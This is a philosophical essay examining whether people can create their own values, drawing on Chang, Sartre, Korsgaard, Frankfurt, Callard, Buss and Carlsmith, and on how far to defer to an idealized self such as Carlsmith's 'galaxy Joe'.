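Imagine a student choosing between a post in philosophy and a post in architecture. She has looked into both thoroughly and thinks neither would be a better career for her. Now suppose the architects offer her another £500 a year. If the two original posts were equally good, the improved architecture post would be better than the philosophy post, and the extra £500 would settle her choice. It doesn't, and it would be odd if it did, so the original posts were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

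The argument assumes the student is right that neither career is better. Perhaps one is better by much more than £500 a year and she can't tell which. Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), allows that we may never know in a strict sense that our reasons have failed to settle a choice. But she thinks we can be practically certain of it, as we can be that we turned off the lights, and that it would then be irrational to keep checking. This shows that the student may stop looking for an answer, but there may still be one.

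She might also conclude that the two careers can't be compared at all. Defenders of parity usually reply that a terrible architecture post, unpaid and under a bullying boss, would plainly be worse than the philosophy post. If that post were improved in small steps, it is hard to believe that any one step would make the comparison impossible. Campbell used similar reasoning about a meal and a game of catch, but he concluded that the two were too close on a single scale to tell which was better.

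Chang thinks options often cannot be measured on a single scale. The sharp thrill of a bungee jump and the languor of a hot whirlpool bath differ in kind as well as amount. Ranking them with numbers would require an exchange rate between the two kinds of pleasure, such as one having 1.246 times the quality of the other. Nobody believes in such precise rates. Chang questions the common assumption that a rough rate would do, asking why whatever rules out a precise rate would not also rule out a rough one.

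Chang also imagines people who recognize only "better" and "worse" and call everything else incomparable. When a colleague tells one of them that his talk was just as interesting as the colleague's own, he doesn't know whether to feel praised or insulted. We would say he has overlooked the relation "equally good", and she suspects that people who recognize only "better", "worse" and "equally good" have overlooked a relation too.

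But a subjectivist can explain why the £500 doesn't settle the choice without adding a fourth relation. In the earlier example, the acceptable idealized self that most favoured home preferred it to the ship by 7 to 4, and the one that most favoured the ship preferred it by the same margin. Suppose the ship gets a better telephone, which adds 1 to its score for every self. Every self prefers the improved ship to the original, but the self that most favours home still prefers home, by 7 to 5. The improvement would have to add more than 3 for every self to prefer the ship. The small improvement leaves the choice open because the acceptable selves rank the options differently, even though each ranks them in the ordinary way.

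It may not matter to Marta which explanation is right. Chang believes people can create reasons only between options on a par, but her argument starts from the broader idea that given reasons sometimes "run out", which happens whenever they don't favour one option.

### What a commitment does

The 2009 paper's example is a choice between a career as a philosopher and one as a trapeze artist. The person first deliberates in the usual way. Philosophy offers the satisfaction of thinking about deep questions, and the circus offers the thrill of nightly stunts. She weighs these and every other relevant consideration, including any promises she has made, and finds that her reasons don't settle which career to choose.

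At a second stage she can take some consideration to be a reason for one of the careers, and under these conditions doing so makes it one. Chang allows many kinds of consideration, provided they count in favour of the option. It could be her secret delight in wearing sequins, her cousin's whim that she join the circus, or the profits for manufacturers of trapeze rope in Korea. It could also be the thrill, which she has already weighed as a given reason. The new reason, together with the old ones, may then give her most reason to join the circus.

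Chang calls the result a voluntarist reason in this paper and a will-based reason later. Making a commitment in this sense differs from believing that you have a reason, because the belief would be false if the reason didn't already exist. It also differs from promising. If you promise to meet someone for lunch, you have a reason to turn up, but on her account that reason may come from a general principle about keeping promises, which you did not create.

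Marta's father sat through every one of her school concerts. Many daughters could say the same and still go to sea. If Chang is right, Marta can commit herself to this fact and so give herself a further reason to stay, beyond any it already gave her, which makes staying the better-supported choice.

By repeatedly creating reasons through commitment, a person shapes what Chang calls her rational identity, which is roughly who she would be if she always did what she had most reason to do. This need not match her picture of herself. For example, someone who thinks he is shy may have most reason to take up karaoke. Chang imagines a double who starts with the same given reasons as her own. Chang takes the sighting of a rare steam train to matter, while her double takes the sighting of a rare stamp to matter, and they then have most reason to spend their free time differently.

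On Chang's theory, Marta's commitments partly determine what her ideal self is like, which reverses the idealizing subjectivist's picture of how the actual and the ideal self are related. So when her given reasons don't settle which commitment to make, she can't consult her ideal self to find out.

The small-improvement argument raises a difficulty for created reasons. If another £500 a year does not make architecture better than philosophy, it is unclear why a cousin's whim should make the circus better than philosophy, since both add a reason to one side. Chang concedes that a created reason may fail to settle a choice. To settle it, the reason has to be weighty enough to break parity. A whim is not weighty in itself, so presumably the will has to supply the weight as well as the reason. Chang considers a variant of her view on which the will adds weight to an existing reason. But if Marta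 can choose how much her father's concerts weigh, it is less clear that the concerts themselves help settle her choice.

### Whether created reasons can outweigh given ones

If people could create reasons without limit, a gangster could create a reason to murder his rival. G. A. Cohen made this objection to Christine Korsgaard, who also traces reasons to the will. Chang thinks it defeats theories on which all practical reasons come from the will, but not her own. On her view, people can create reasons only when their given reasons don't settle what to do. The gangster's given reasons already require him to leave his rival alone, so he can't create a reason that goes against them.

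Created reasons can still prevail over particular given reasons. If the philosopher's satisfaction and the acrobat's thrill leave the choice open, a commitment can settle it in favour of the circus, even though the satisfaction remains a real reason on the other side. But according to Chang's 2009 paper, a created reason can never override the given reasons taken together.

She thinks this limit makes the power easier to believe in. Most of us would make a mess of a forest scene in watercolours if we started with blank paper, but we might colour it in quite well if a master had drawn the outline.

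The limit is easiest to apply at the moment of choice, because given reasons can change after a commitment is made. Suppose Marta commits herself to the research and accepts the post, and then her father sprains his ankle. The change is small, so if the ship and home were on a par before, they probably still are, and her commitment can still decide the matter. Parity suits commitment well in this respect. If the two options had been exactly equal, the sprain would have made staying at home better, and her commitment would have had no further role.

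Suppose instead that her father has a stroke, and her given reasons now clearly favour staying. Chang says that a person cannot have a voluntarist reason unless her other reasons have run out. Taken literally, this means that Marta's created reason disappears, rather than being outweighed, as soon as her given reasons favour her father. That gives the right answer about what she should do, but people often expect a commitment to still give them some reason when circumstances turn against it. A woman who has devoted ten years to a struggling orchestra may think that her devotion is a reason to continue even if, without it, she would have slightly more reason to leave. A defender could reply that ten years of friendships and half-finished plans are given reasons, and that they explain her attitude. That is plausible, but it means the will explains less.

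### Deciding as a reason

Some philosophers object that if deciding to do something could itself be a reason to do it, anybody could make a foolish plan more reasonable just by adopting it. This is called the bootstrapping objection.

Chang agrees that willing an option is not a good way to get a reason for it. She discusses an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone chooses between a banana, which has potassium, and a pear, which has vitamin C. His reasons don't settle the choice, and he wills to have the banana. If the potassium didn't give him most reason to choose the banana before he willed it, it can't do so merely because he willed it. That would count the potassium twice, and he could just as well have counted the vitamin C twice.

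Chang also does not think that willing an option always strengthens the case for it. Suppose someone must either betray a friend or let a stranger suffer pain, and their reasons do not settle which. If they will that the stranger suffer, they may have less reason to choose that option than before, because it may be worse to cause suffering that one has willed. So Chang holds that a person wills that some consideration be a reason, and leaves open how much that reason will add to the case for the option.

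This answers the objection about foolish plans. A foolish plan is worse than the alternatives, so a created reason cannot support it. Double-counting is harder to avoid, because Chang lets the acrobat weigh the thrill as one reason and then take it as a second. She replies that one consideration can provide two reasons if they have different sources, just as one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force.

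The analogy shows that two reasons with the same content are possible. But we have independent evidence of electromagnetic forces, since a charged apple behaves differently from an uncharged one. To find similar evidence of a created reason, we would have to remove everything else that usually comes with a commitment. Suppose Marta committed to the research a minute ago. She has told nobody and bought nothing, and her desires haven't changed. Chang has to say that Marta may already have most reason to go to sea, in which case staying home would be a mistake. Some people will find this natural, because she has settled what matters to her. Others will say that she has only made up her mind, and that the reasons will come later, when she has a cabin and a crew that expects her. It is hard to see what could decide between these descriptions, and a subjectivist who accepts the second can tell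 Marta most of what she needs to hear.

### Reasons one can undo

Marta can also change her mind. Cohen raised this difficulty with the example of a sovereign who can repeal his own law whenever it becomes inconvenient. It is unclear in what sense such a law binds him. Chang calls the corresponding difficulty for created reasons the bindingness problem. Reasons are supposed to guide us, and it is hard to see how something we created could do that.

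Chang does not think that earlier philosophers of the will solved this problem. Kant held that a rational person must will in accordance with a moral law, the Categorical Imperative, and so is not free to will just anything. Chang asks what reason that person has to obey this requirement. If the reason is independent of the will, then the will is not the source of the person's reasons. If the answer is another requirement on willing, the same question applies to that requirement. Existentialists such as Sartre avoid the problem by denying that there are any reasons before we choose, which Chang regards as giving up on reasons altogether.

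Her own theory illustrates the sovereign's position especially clearly, because she says in the 2009 paper that a person may take a consideration as a reason and then "untake" it if she changes her mind. A defender of her theory could reply that given reasons can disappear too, for instance through depression or a pill. Someone who loves concerts has a reason to go to one tonight. If she becomes depressed and would no longer enjoy the music, she loses that reason, but nobody concludes that it was never a real reason. Very few reasons could bind people if a reason had to be indestructible to do so.

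This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a reason must be permanent, but it doesn't answer Cohen's worry, which is about a person's power to release herself. The depressed concert-goer hasn't released herself from anything. The pill is a closer comparison because she can choose to take it, but she has to get it and swallow it, and until she does, her love of music counts against taking it. Similarly, a father worn out by looking after his child has a strong reason not to take a pill that would make him stop caring, and that reason comes from the care the pill would remove. Marta doesn't need a pill, because she only has to stop taking the research as a reason. One could say that her commitment counts against being cancelled for as long as it lasts, but there is no interval in which it could hold her back. Chang can't dismiss this difference between direct and indirect control as unimportant,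 because she relied on it to distinguish willing a reason from hiring a hypnotist to produce a desire.

A created reason can still guide someone who isn't reconsidering it. If Marta has committed herself to the research and misses the deadline because she can't be bothered with the forms, she has made a mistake by the standard she set. She hasn't made a mistake by that standard if she misses the deadline because she no longer takes the research as a reason. Even she may find it hard to tell which has happened.

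Given reasons may help to keep the student steady. Suppose she turns down an architecture post at £30,500 for the philosophy post, and then gives up philosophy for an architecture post at £30,000. Each choice was between options on a par, but she has ended up with a worse post than one she turned down. Chang suggests that, once the student has chosen philosophy over the better-paid post, she arguably has most reason to keep it when the worse-paid one comes along. This reason comes from her past choice and the loss she would otherwise suffer, so she can't remove it at will. Similarly, a promise to the crew would do more to keep Marta steady through a miserable week at sea than a commitment of her own, because the crew would have to release her from it.

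So created reasons bind less firmly than many given ones. A created reason can still make one of the two lives the better choice for Marta, even if she could easily get rid of that reason. The weakness matters more if she hopes her commitment will replace the fixed standard that an ideal self was supposed to provide.

### What Carlsmith can borrow

Carlsmith says he takes terminology and inspiration from a paper of Chang's, though the substance may differ. The paper is most likely *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, which appeared a few months before his June 2021 essay and centers on the contrast between the Passivist and Activist Views. It cannot be *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, which came out the year after his essay.

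Chang's and Carlsmith's views differ in substance. In the mixed theory that Chang favours, independent normative facts limit what people are free to commit themselves to. The gangster can't create a reason for murder because those facts already rule it out. Carlsmith doesn't believe in such facts, so on his view no such facts limit people's commitments.

He could use desires for this instead. On the 2009 paper's account, given reasons can come from either normative reality or a person's desires, so a subjectivist can adopt the two stages of deliberation without becoming a realist. Marta wants to do the research and to be with her father, and these desires rule out taking the post and resigning after a month. They don't settle whether she should go for two years or stay, so she can commit herself to either. The combination seems sensible, but it limits only people whose desires are already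 fairly decent. If a gangster wants his rival dead and nothing else he wants counts against it, his given reasons favour the murder, and he doesn't need to create any.

A subjectivist also has to say whose desires set the limits. If they are Marta's actual desires, she can find out more or less where she stands, but some of those desires may rest on mistakes. If they are her ideal self's desires, she can't tell whether her reasons have run out until she knows which idealization counts, and Carlsmith thinks she has to make creative choices to settle that too. In Chang's account, commitment comes at the second stage, after the first has finished. Carlsmith needs something like commitment from the beginning, when there may not yet be any settled given reasons to limit it.

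Chang's theory gives the least support to his boldest claim, that his friend may reject an ideal self who turns out to be a Voldemort even if every idealization leads to the same one. Suppose the friend's given reasons come from what his ideal self wants. Every version of that self wants the same thing, so those reasons have not run out, and Chang's theory implies that he cannot create a reason to resist. If his given reasons come from his actual kindness, he already has a reason to resist and doesn't need to create one. He can create a reason against becoming a Voldemort only if his given reasons are divided, and in that case the ideal self's verdict was not decisive to begin with.

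Carlsmith and Chang also disagree about whether a creative choice can go wrong. Carlsmith calls such choices in a sense infallible, because the person choosing is not trying to match anything. For Chang, someone can be practically certain that her given reasons do not settle the choice and still be wrong. If Marta commits herself to the research when her given reasons in fact favour her father, she has not created a reason to go, however sincere her commitment.

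## Whether choosing one's values is more than arbitrary picking

Chang explains how Marta could gain a further reason to go to sea by committing herself to the research, but not why she should commit herself to the research rather than to her father. If something Marta already values leads her to the research, her choice only applies that value and creates nothing new. If nothing she values leads her there, she might as well toss a coin, and it is hard to see how that could settle what matters to her. Carlsmith expects people to object that choices which don't conform to a standard would be arbitrary, mere "pickings", and he is moderately optimistic that there is a reply.

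### Picking and choosing

Philosophers use "picking" in a technical sense that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser set out in 1977. People choose when they decide on the basis of reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent between the options. In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone who may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical ones. He has a reason to take a sweet, since he would rather have one than none, but no reason to take one rather than another. Ullmann-Margalit thinks people pick all the time, for instance from a row of identical soup cans in a supermarket.

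A decision is a case of picking when the person's preferences are symmetrical, however much is at stake. A skydiver deciding between two identical parachutes is picking, even though her life depends on taking one.

Marta doesn't seem to be picking in this sense. Someone who picked a sweet wouldn't mind if it were swapped for its neighbour, but Marta would mind a great deal if she decided to stay at home and woke up on the ship. A penny taped to one of the sweets would settle which to take, but a better telephone on the ship doesn't settle her choice. Carlsmith similarly expects creative choices to differ from the one facing Buridan's ass, the donkey placed between two equal bales of hay in an old philosophical example, because creative choices don't leave the person indifferent.

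Ullmann-Margalit (2007) says in *Difficult Choices* that difficult choices typically involve important consequences and clashes of values. She argues that rational choice theory cannot accommodate them, because someone who only wants to maximize some value can at most find the calculation hard. If Marta were such a person and her calculation ended in a tie, she could only pick.

But someone can care about both options without having a reason to prefer either. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning strangers would be horrified to lose either, and she may still have to choose arbitrarily. Marta's distress shows that she isn't indifferent, but her decision may be no better grounded than the lifeguard's.

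Ullmann-Margalit also suggests that picking may underlie what we are, "at the core of our being". We could keep asking Marta why she values the research, and then why she values whatever she mentions, until she reached something she values for no further reason, but that wouldn't show that she picked it. She came to love her father, for example, without picking or choosing, much as she learned her first language. So the worry about arbitrariness applies mainly to values people acquire by deciding.

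Ullmann-Margalit calls some of these decisions "opting". A person opts when she knowingly takes an irreversible step that will change her central beliefs and desires. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. A person who opts can do everything right by her present values, but the decision will give her different ones, and people will judge the rationality of her later actions by those. She can't know beforehand what having them will be like. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that the usual notion of rational choice doesn't cover opting, although she doesn't think this makes people who opt mad.

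She leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she says people can reasonably avoid opting by breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry. Marta could ask to sail with the crew for a week before signing on, though she may not learn much in a week about what two years would be like.

Ullmann-Margalit also says that the rejected option keeps a "shadow presence" in the person's life. The person may judge how well her life has gone partly by comparing it with the life she turned down, which people don't do after picking a can of soup.

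### Sartre's student

The best-known example of someone choosing between values comes from Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). One of his pupils had lost his elder brother in the German offensive of 1940 and wanted to avenge him by joining the Free French in England. But the pupil's mother lived only for him, having been deeply hurt by his brother's death and by his father's inclination to collaborate with the Germans. He would certainly help her by staying, whereas if he left, he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

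Sartre argues that no moral theory could settle what the student should do. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but did not settle whether his mother or his comrades had the greater claim to his love, or which road was harder. Kant held that people should be treated as ends and never merely as means, but the student risked treating the people fighting for him merely as means if he stayed, and his mother if he left.

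The student thought he should follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre replied that the student could only find out whether he loved his mother enough to stay by staying, so he couldn't use his love to justify staying. Asking for advice wouldn't help either, since someone who consults a priest from the resistance already knows roughly what the priest will say. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent."

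Sartre exaggerates how little people know about their feelings before they act. A man may know that he couldn't bear to leave his mother. But the argument has some force when the feelings are close in strength and depend partly on what the person decides. The point about advisers also applies to idealization. If Marta knows that reading the explorer's biography last will make her go to sea, she decides where to go when she chooses the order of the books.

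Critics complained that, on Sartre's view, it doesn't matter what anyone chooses. He replied that people can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice, and that they are responsible for what they choose. This doesn't answer the objection, because the lifeguard can't avoid choosing either, and she is also responsible for what she does.

Sartre's comparison with art is more helpful. People don't think a Picasso is arbitrary just because there was no particular picture he ought to have painted. Sartre says values appear in the coherence of the picture as the artist works on it. For example, once a painter has put a bright red in one corner, some greens will look wrong beside it, though nothing required him to use red. So a free decision can create standards for later ones. This doesn't explain how the first decision could be more than arbitrary, if the painter really starts with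 a blank canvas.

The philosopher Charles Taylor objects that the student already has values when he chooses. As Middelkoop explains, Taylor thinks a person can make the kind of radical choice Sartre describes only if she already engages in "strong evaluation", which means recognizing some desires and ways of living as worthier than others, not just as more strongly desired. The student faces a dilemma only because his mother and his country already have a claim on him. If these claims came from his own choice, he could end the dilemma by dropping one of them. He could also turn a trivial choice, such as whether to buy an ice cream, into an agonizing dilemma.

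Taylor also claims that nobody can do without strong evaluation. *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) examines his view that a person without such a framework would be in a crisis, which he calls, perhaps misleadingly, "an identity crisis".

Sartre could reply that the claims bind the student because of a choice he made earlier. According to Varga's *Existential choices*, Sartre thinks that a fundamental project largely defines who we are, and that this project rests on a radical choice that shapes our lives as a whole. But the same problem arises for that choice, since the student made it either because of values he already had or for no reason.

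Taylor therefore seems right that the student doesn't invent the claims. But his objection doesn't show that anything other than the student's decision settles which claim should take priority. Existing values can limit a choice without determining it, so creating a value need not mean creating it from nothing. Still, choosing among the options that existing values leave open may be no less arbitrary than a coin toss.

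### Korsgaard and the unified agent

Christine Korsgaard, best known on this subject for *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), thinks that the need to be a single agent limits what people can choose. People value themselves under descriptions such as "daughter" or "scientist", and these "practical identities", as she calls them, give them reasons. Buss (2022), in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, quotes her as saying that to violate the self-conceptions most important to us "is to lose your integrity and so your identity". For Korsgaard, acting is also how a person makes herself into one agent. If Marta accepted the post on Monday, withdrew on Tuesday and accepted again on Wednesday, just because her mood had changed, there would be a series of impulses but nobody in charge of them. To act at all, she has to decide on principles she can continue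 to stand by.

On this account, Marta finds most of her identities, since she was born a daughter and grew up admiring scientists, but she creates the way they fit together. She can go wrong by acting in ways that bring those identities into conflict. Korsgaard also argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in herself and in others, so an identity as a hired killer would be a mistake too.

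But Marta could toss a coin, go to sea and stand by the result for the rest of her life. She would then be as unified as if she had thought about it for a year. The requirement of unity rules out dithering, and perhaps cruelty, but it allows either of the lives she is considering.

David Enoch questions whether the requirement that agents be unified has any authority. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who doesn't care whether she is an agent and is content to be a "shmagent", someone much like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. Telling her that agents must be unified gives her no reason to become more unified. Similarly, someone who has written a good thirteen-line poem has no reason to add a line just because sonnets have fourteen.

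Defenders of Korsgaard's approach reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because only an agent can ask for reasons or decide not to be an agent. Enoch objects that being unable to avoid an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day can't avoid playing, but he may have no reason to try to win.

Enoch's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to derive all reasons from the nature of agency. It matters less to Marta, because she has her own reasons to be fairly unified. Someone who changes her mind every day cannot do good research or look after a frail man. But these reasons come from what she already cares about.

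### What a person cannot help caring about

Harry Frankfurt thinks people discover their deepest values. He developed the idea in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), where he uses the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could do no other. Frankfurt calls this kind of inability "volitional necessity". A person under it can't bring herself to act against something she cares about, and she doesn't want to be able to. In one of his examples, a mother decides after careful thought that giving up her child for adoption would be best, then finds she can't do it. She differs from an addict who can't stop himself but wishes he could.

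If Frankfurt is right, even a coin toss might help Marta. If the coin lands in favor of the ship and she feels sick at the thought of leaving her father, she may have discovered that she can't go. She wouldn't have created this limit, even though on Frankfurt's view her father is important to her because she cares about him. She can also be wrong about what she cares about, since people often learn what they can't give up only when they are about to lose it.

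Frankfurt leaves little room for the thought that someone might care about the wrong thing. A fanatic may be unable to stop caring about his cause, and be wholeheartedly glad that he can't. The essay *Charles Taylor* explains that Taylor welcomed Frankfurt's emphasis on people's ability to evaluate their own desires but thought it was incomplete. He added strong evaluation, in which people ask whether what they care about is worthy of them.

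Frankfurt's account also works best for people who discover only one such limit. Marta may find that she can't stop caring about her father or the research, but could bring herself to leave either one for two years. Then she has no further limits to discover. Frankfurt sometimes says that a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, but if Marta has to do that, she again has to make a decision that her existing cares don't settle.

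### Growing into a value

All of this assumes that Marta either already has a value or has to acquire it in a single decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people often acquire values gradually, by working towards them. She describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although she can't yet hear what is good about it. The student may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. The chocolate doesn't fully explain why she is there, and neither does the value of the music, which she doesn't yet properly appreciate.

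Callard calls the student's reason for listening "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a better reason the student hopes to have later. The student knows that she grasps the value poorly, and if a symphony bores her, she takes this as a sign that she still has something to learn. On Callard's account, the person the student is trying to become sets the standard for her efforts.

This is an attractive answer to the original problem. The student's dim sense of the music's value guides her, so her choice isn't arbitrary, but she isn't just applying values she already has, because she doesn't yet love the music. Marta may be in the same position if she has met scientists who love life at sea and senses that they have something she lacks. She would be creating a new version of herself, and she could still make mistakes, such as confusing a love of the sea with a love of telling people about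 it.

But an idealizing subjectivist has trouble using this answer. Callard treats the change as learning, so the student's later view of the music has to be better than her earlier one. That makes sense if music has a value that people can appreciate more or less well. But if its value for the student depends on her own attitudes, the subjectivist needs another way to distinguish learning to love music from learning to love cruelty, since someone who learns either will think she now understands something she used to miss. Carlsmith's altruist faces the same difficulty with the novel that turns its readers into egoists.

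Callard's account also doesn't settle which life Marta should grow into. She could spend two years learning to love the work at sea or learning the patience to look after an old man.

### Personal ideals

Sarah Buss gives a more detailed account of how much of a value can be inherited and how much remains to be worked out. She argues that personal ideals, such as being a good enough daughter, neighbour or philosopher, affect how people see their circumstances. A woman who has internalized the ideal of being a good enough daughter sees her mother's illness as a reason to help, and as requiring some effort from her, without first consulting a general principle.

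According to Buss, someone who holds an ideal also assumes that it is a good way to be, and she can always wonder whether it really is. Velleman had objected that "the good" is too empty a target for anyone to aim at, like "the quarry" for a hunter who hasn't been told what to hunt. Buss replies that if people decide to hunt for mushrooms, it makes no sense to ask whether they should really be looking for foxes. But if they are looking for the best mushrooms, they can always ask whether the ones they have found are good enough. She thinks ideals are like this. A person needs some idea of what a good daughter does, but she can treat it as provisional.

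Ideals become more definite as people apply them. A mother whose daughter insists on wearing her pyjamas to school has to work out what a good mother would do, and her other ideals, such as kindness, will affect her answer. Buss says she wishes she understood how this can be a process of learning. When someone revises her idea of what an ideal involves, she often changes the ideal itself, even if she feels she is only understanding it better.

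Buss gives the example of foot-binding in China, where for centuries parents who wanted to be good parents bound their daughters' feet. When people stopped, they may have realized that good parenting required something different in a changed society, or that earlier parents had not been as good as they thought. It is hard to say which, or how much of the new ideal they therefore discovered.

Marta inherited the ideal of being a good daughter, but that ideal leaves open whether a good enough daughter may leave a frail father for two years. She might decide that she may if her sister moves in with him and she telephones every week. This decision would make her ideal more definite, and she would have reasons for it, so she wouldn't be picking arbitrarily. But Buss insists that nobody can simply decide what counts as living up to an ideal, and Marta can't decide that forgetting about her father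 counts as being a good enough daughter.

This seems the most plausible of the four as a description of how people form their values, but it doesn't guarantee Marta an answer. She could also decide that a good enough scientist may turn down a voyage, and then her ideals would fit together just as well if she stayed at home.

Buss also doesn't think people should always remove conflicts between their ideals. She imagines a woman who can save a small child's life only by insulting the child and locking her in a dark room. The woman has overriding reason to do it, but Buss thinks she still violates a requirement of kindness. If she changed her idea of kindness whenever it was inconvenient, she would hardly be committed to kindness. So Marta might have most reason to go to sea and still fail her father by going. Someone who picks one can of soup over another doesn't risk failing anyone in this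 way.

Buss leaves more room for mistakes than Frankfurt does. A person can be wrong about what her ideal requires and also about whether it is worth having. Buss mentions that someone whose ideal is to be a good enough hit woman could be profoundly mistaken. But she sets aside what would justify an ideal, which a subjectivist has to explain. The subjectivist can say that the hit woman is mistaken by her own standards if her other ideals count against murder, but if none of them do, Buss's account gives the subjectivist no further way to show that she is wrong.

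### Whether such choices can be mistaken

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, a reader whom Carlsmith calls Richard objected to the claim that choices that create values are in a sense "infallible". He thought it would be odd to call someone's taste in food infallible, and that at a certain level the word "correct" stops making sense. He wasn't sure that choices belong to this level, which might contain only things people don't see themselves as controlling, such as instincts, desires and tastes. He also asked why these choices must be non-arbitrary when people have only arbitrary desires and instincts to start from.

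Carlsmith agreed that "infallible" may have the wrong implications, and that the choices might turn out to be arbitrary. But he thought it was worth trying to understand why choosing a career feels different from choosing a bale of hay, even if neither has a right answer. He added that part of the puzzle is that these choices feel as though they could be mistakes, while desires feel less that way to him. If he had to choose between a world of happy puppies and a strange world that his idealized self preferred, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake.

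Richard seems right about the choice that remains after Marta has drawn all the guidance she can from her ideals, her cares and the facts. If nothing favours either life, her choice can't be incorrect, but calling it infallible makes it sound as if she got something right.

The feeling Carlsmith describes is still reasonable, because Marta can't be sure that she has reached this point. She may have misjudged how frail her father is, may care about him more than she realizes, or may have overlooked something that being a good daughter requires. She can also go wrong after she has chosen, for instance by going to sea for the research and then neglecting it for two years. These possibilities are enough to explain why she might worry about making a mistake, so the worry is weak evidence that the final choice itself could be wrong.

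If Marta did toss a coin at that point, she might not lose much. If it came down for staying at home, she would still have to cook for her father, sit through his stories and turn down other ships. Sartre goes too far in saying that there is no love apart from the deeds of love, since Marta loved her father before she did any of these things. But after she had done them for two years, he would probably matter more to her than the research, and she would have reasons to stay that she didn't have when she tossed the coin.

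## How far to defer to an idealized self

Someone who has to settle some of her values herself can still ask for advice. Carlsmith thinks each of us can consult countless hypothetical advisors, including idealized versions of ourselves, and decide how far to follow each one. She would be foolish to ignore an idealized self who had seen more than she has just because that self has no authority over her. It is harder to say how much she should trust an advisor who wants things she can't understand.

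### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith suspects that anyone with full information would be more like a god than a well-read person. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him the world he would most like to create. There, intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, which are computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. Asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no. The ordinary Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

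One reason to trust galaxy Joe is that he knows everything the ordinary Joe knows, including why puppies are appealing, and still prefers the machines. The ordinary Joe may be like a small child who can't see why adults would rather talk than play, and who is a poor judge of what she will enjoy at thirty. Carlsmith also finds it natural to ask how he would feel about the machines if he really understood them, and the question seems to have an answer.

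But the ordinary Joe can test only galaxy Joe's knowledge, and he would be relying on galaxy Joe's values too. If galaxy Joe predicted next year's weather correctly, that would show he was well informed, but a robot that cared only about paperclips could make the same predictions. A doctor's record of successful treatments gives her patients a reason to trust her because they want what she is trying to achieve. To trust galaxy Joe in the same way, Joe needs to know whether they still want the same things, which correct predictions wouldn't show.

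One reader of Carlsmith's essay said he would trust a cleverer version of himself only within the limits of what human evolution has produced. He drew on the writer R. Scott Bakker, who argues that our mental shortcuts work only while the systems they deal with stay much the same. People who re-engineered their own minds would enter what Bakker calls "crash space", where the shortcuts fail. This is a good reason to be careful with galaxy Joe even if there are no independent values. It also means Joe shouldn't put much weight on his unease, since his sense of whom to trust developed among ordinary humans.

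If Joe had to choose today, he could reasonably choose the puppies. He would only have to show that he had no reason of his own to want the machines, not that galaxy Joe was wrong. It would be different if galaxy Joe warned him that the puppies would starve, because Joe already cares whether they starve.

### Insight and manipulation

Carlsmith's example of a novel that turns altruists into egoists raises the same problem on a human scale. In another of his examples, suggested by Carl Shulman, people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine routinely come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. They think this because the machine sends their brains very strong reward signals, though travel, good food and love also work partly by rewarding the brain. Suppose a man who values many things besides pleasure learns that the machine would convert him too. He could see this as an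 addiction he would be glad to have, or as discovering how good bliss really is.

The machine shows him what extreme bliss is like, which Sobel would want an ideal self to know, but it may also train him to want more. One could try to separate these effects by asking how he would rank bliss if he remembered it accurately but the rewards had not changed his motives. If he would care about his friends and his work as before, training produced most of the change. If the accurate memory alone would change what he values, it is harder to say that the machine manipulated him.

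In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes similar dangers for people who reflect under ideal conditions. They might read a story like *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's novel in praise of self-interest, but persuasive to almost everybody. Or they might taste a sweet so delicious that they would give up all their other values to eat more of it, and this might feel to them like accepting a new morality centred on sweets. Gloor thinks some arguments appeal to people because they exploit how our minds work, not because they show us what we want.

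One possible test, which Carlsmith discussed with Shulman, is to distrust persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. Suppose an orator called Bob can convince anyone of anything, and he convinces Marta that she should go to sea. If someone had paid him to argue the opposite, she would now be just as certain that she should stay. Her certainty is therefore evidence of Bob's skill, but not evidence that she should go.

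As Carlsmith points out, many ordinary attachments would fail this test. If Marta had grown up in another town, she would have been attached to that one, and if another man had brought her up, she would probably have loved him as she loves her father. Few people would call this manipulation. But the novel passes the test, because it converts readers through its content, and a book about gardening would not have the same effect.

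People normally distrust someone like Bob because his success doesn't depend on whether he is right. A subjectivist can't raise this objection about values, but she can raise it about facts. Bob claims to be showing Marta something about the two lives, so it matters that he could have made her believe anything. When Marta loves her father, she isn't claiming that he is better than other fathers, so it doesn't matter that she might have loved another man instead. The test seems reasonable for persuasion that people mistake for information, and it needn't count against attachments.

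Before reading the novel, the altruist could find out how it converts people. If it weakens their sympathy, he has a good reason not to read it. If it shows them that they were altruistic mostly because they wanted praise, he may prefer to know, as Carlsmith's Betty might about her cause. In both cases he relies on what he cares about now, so a committed egoist could ask the same question and reach a different conclusion.

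### The ghost and its civilization

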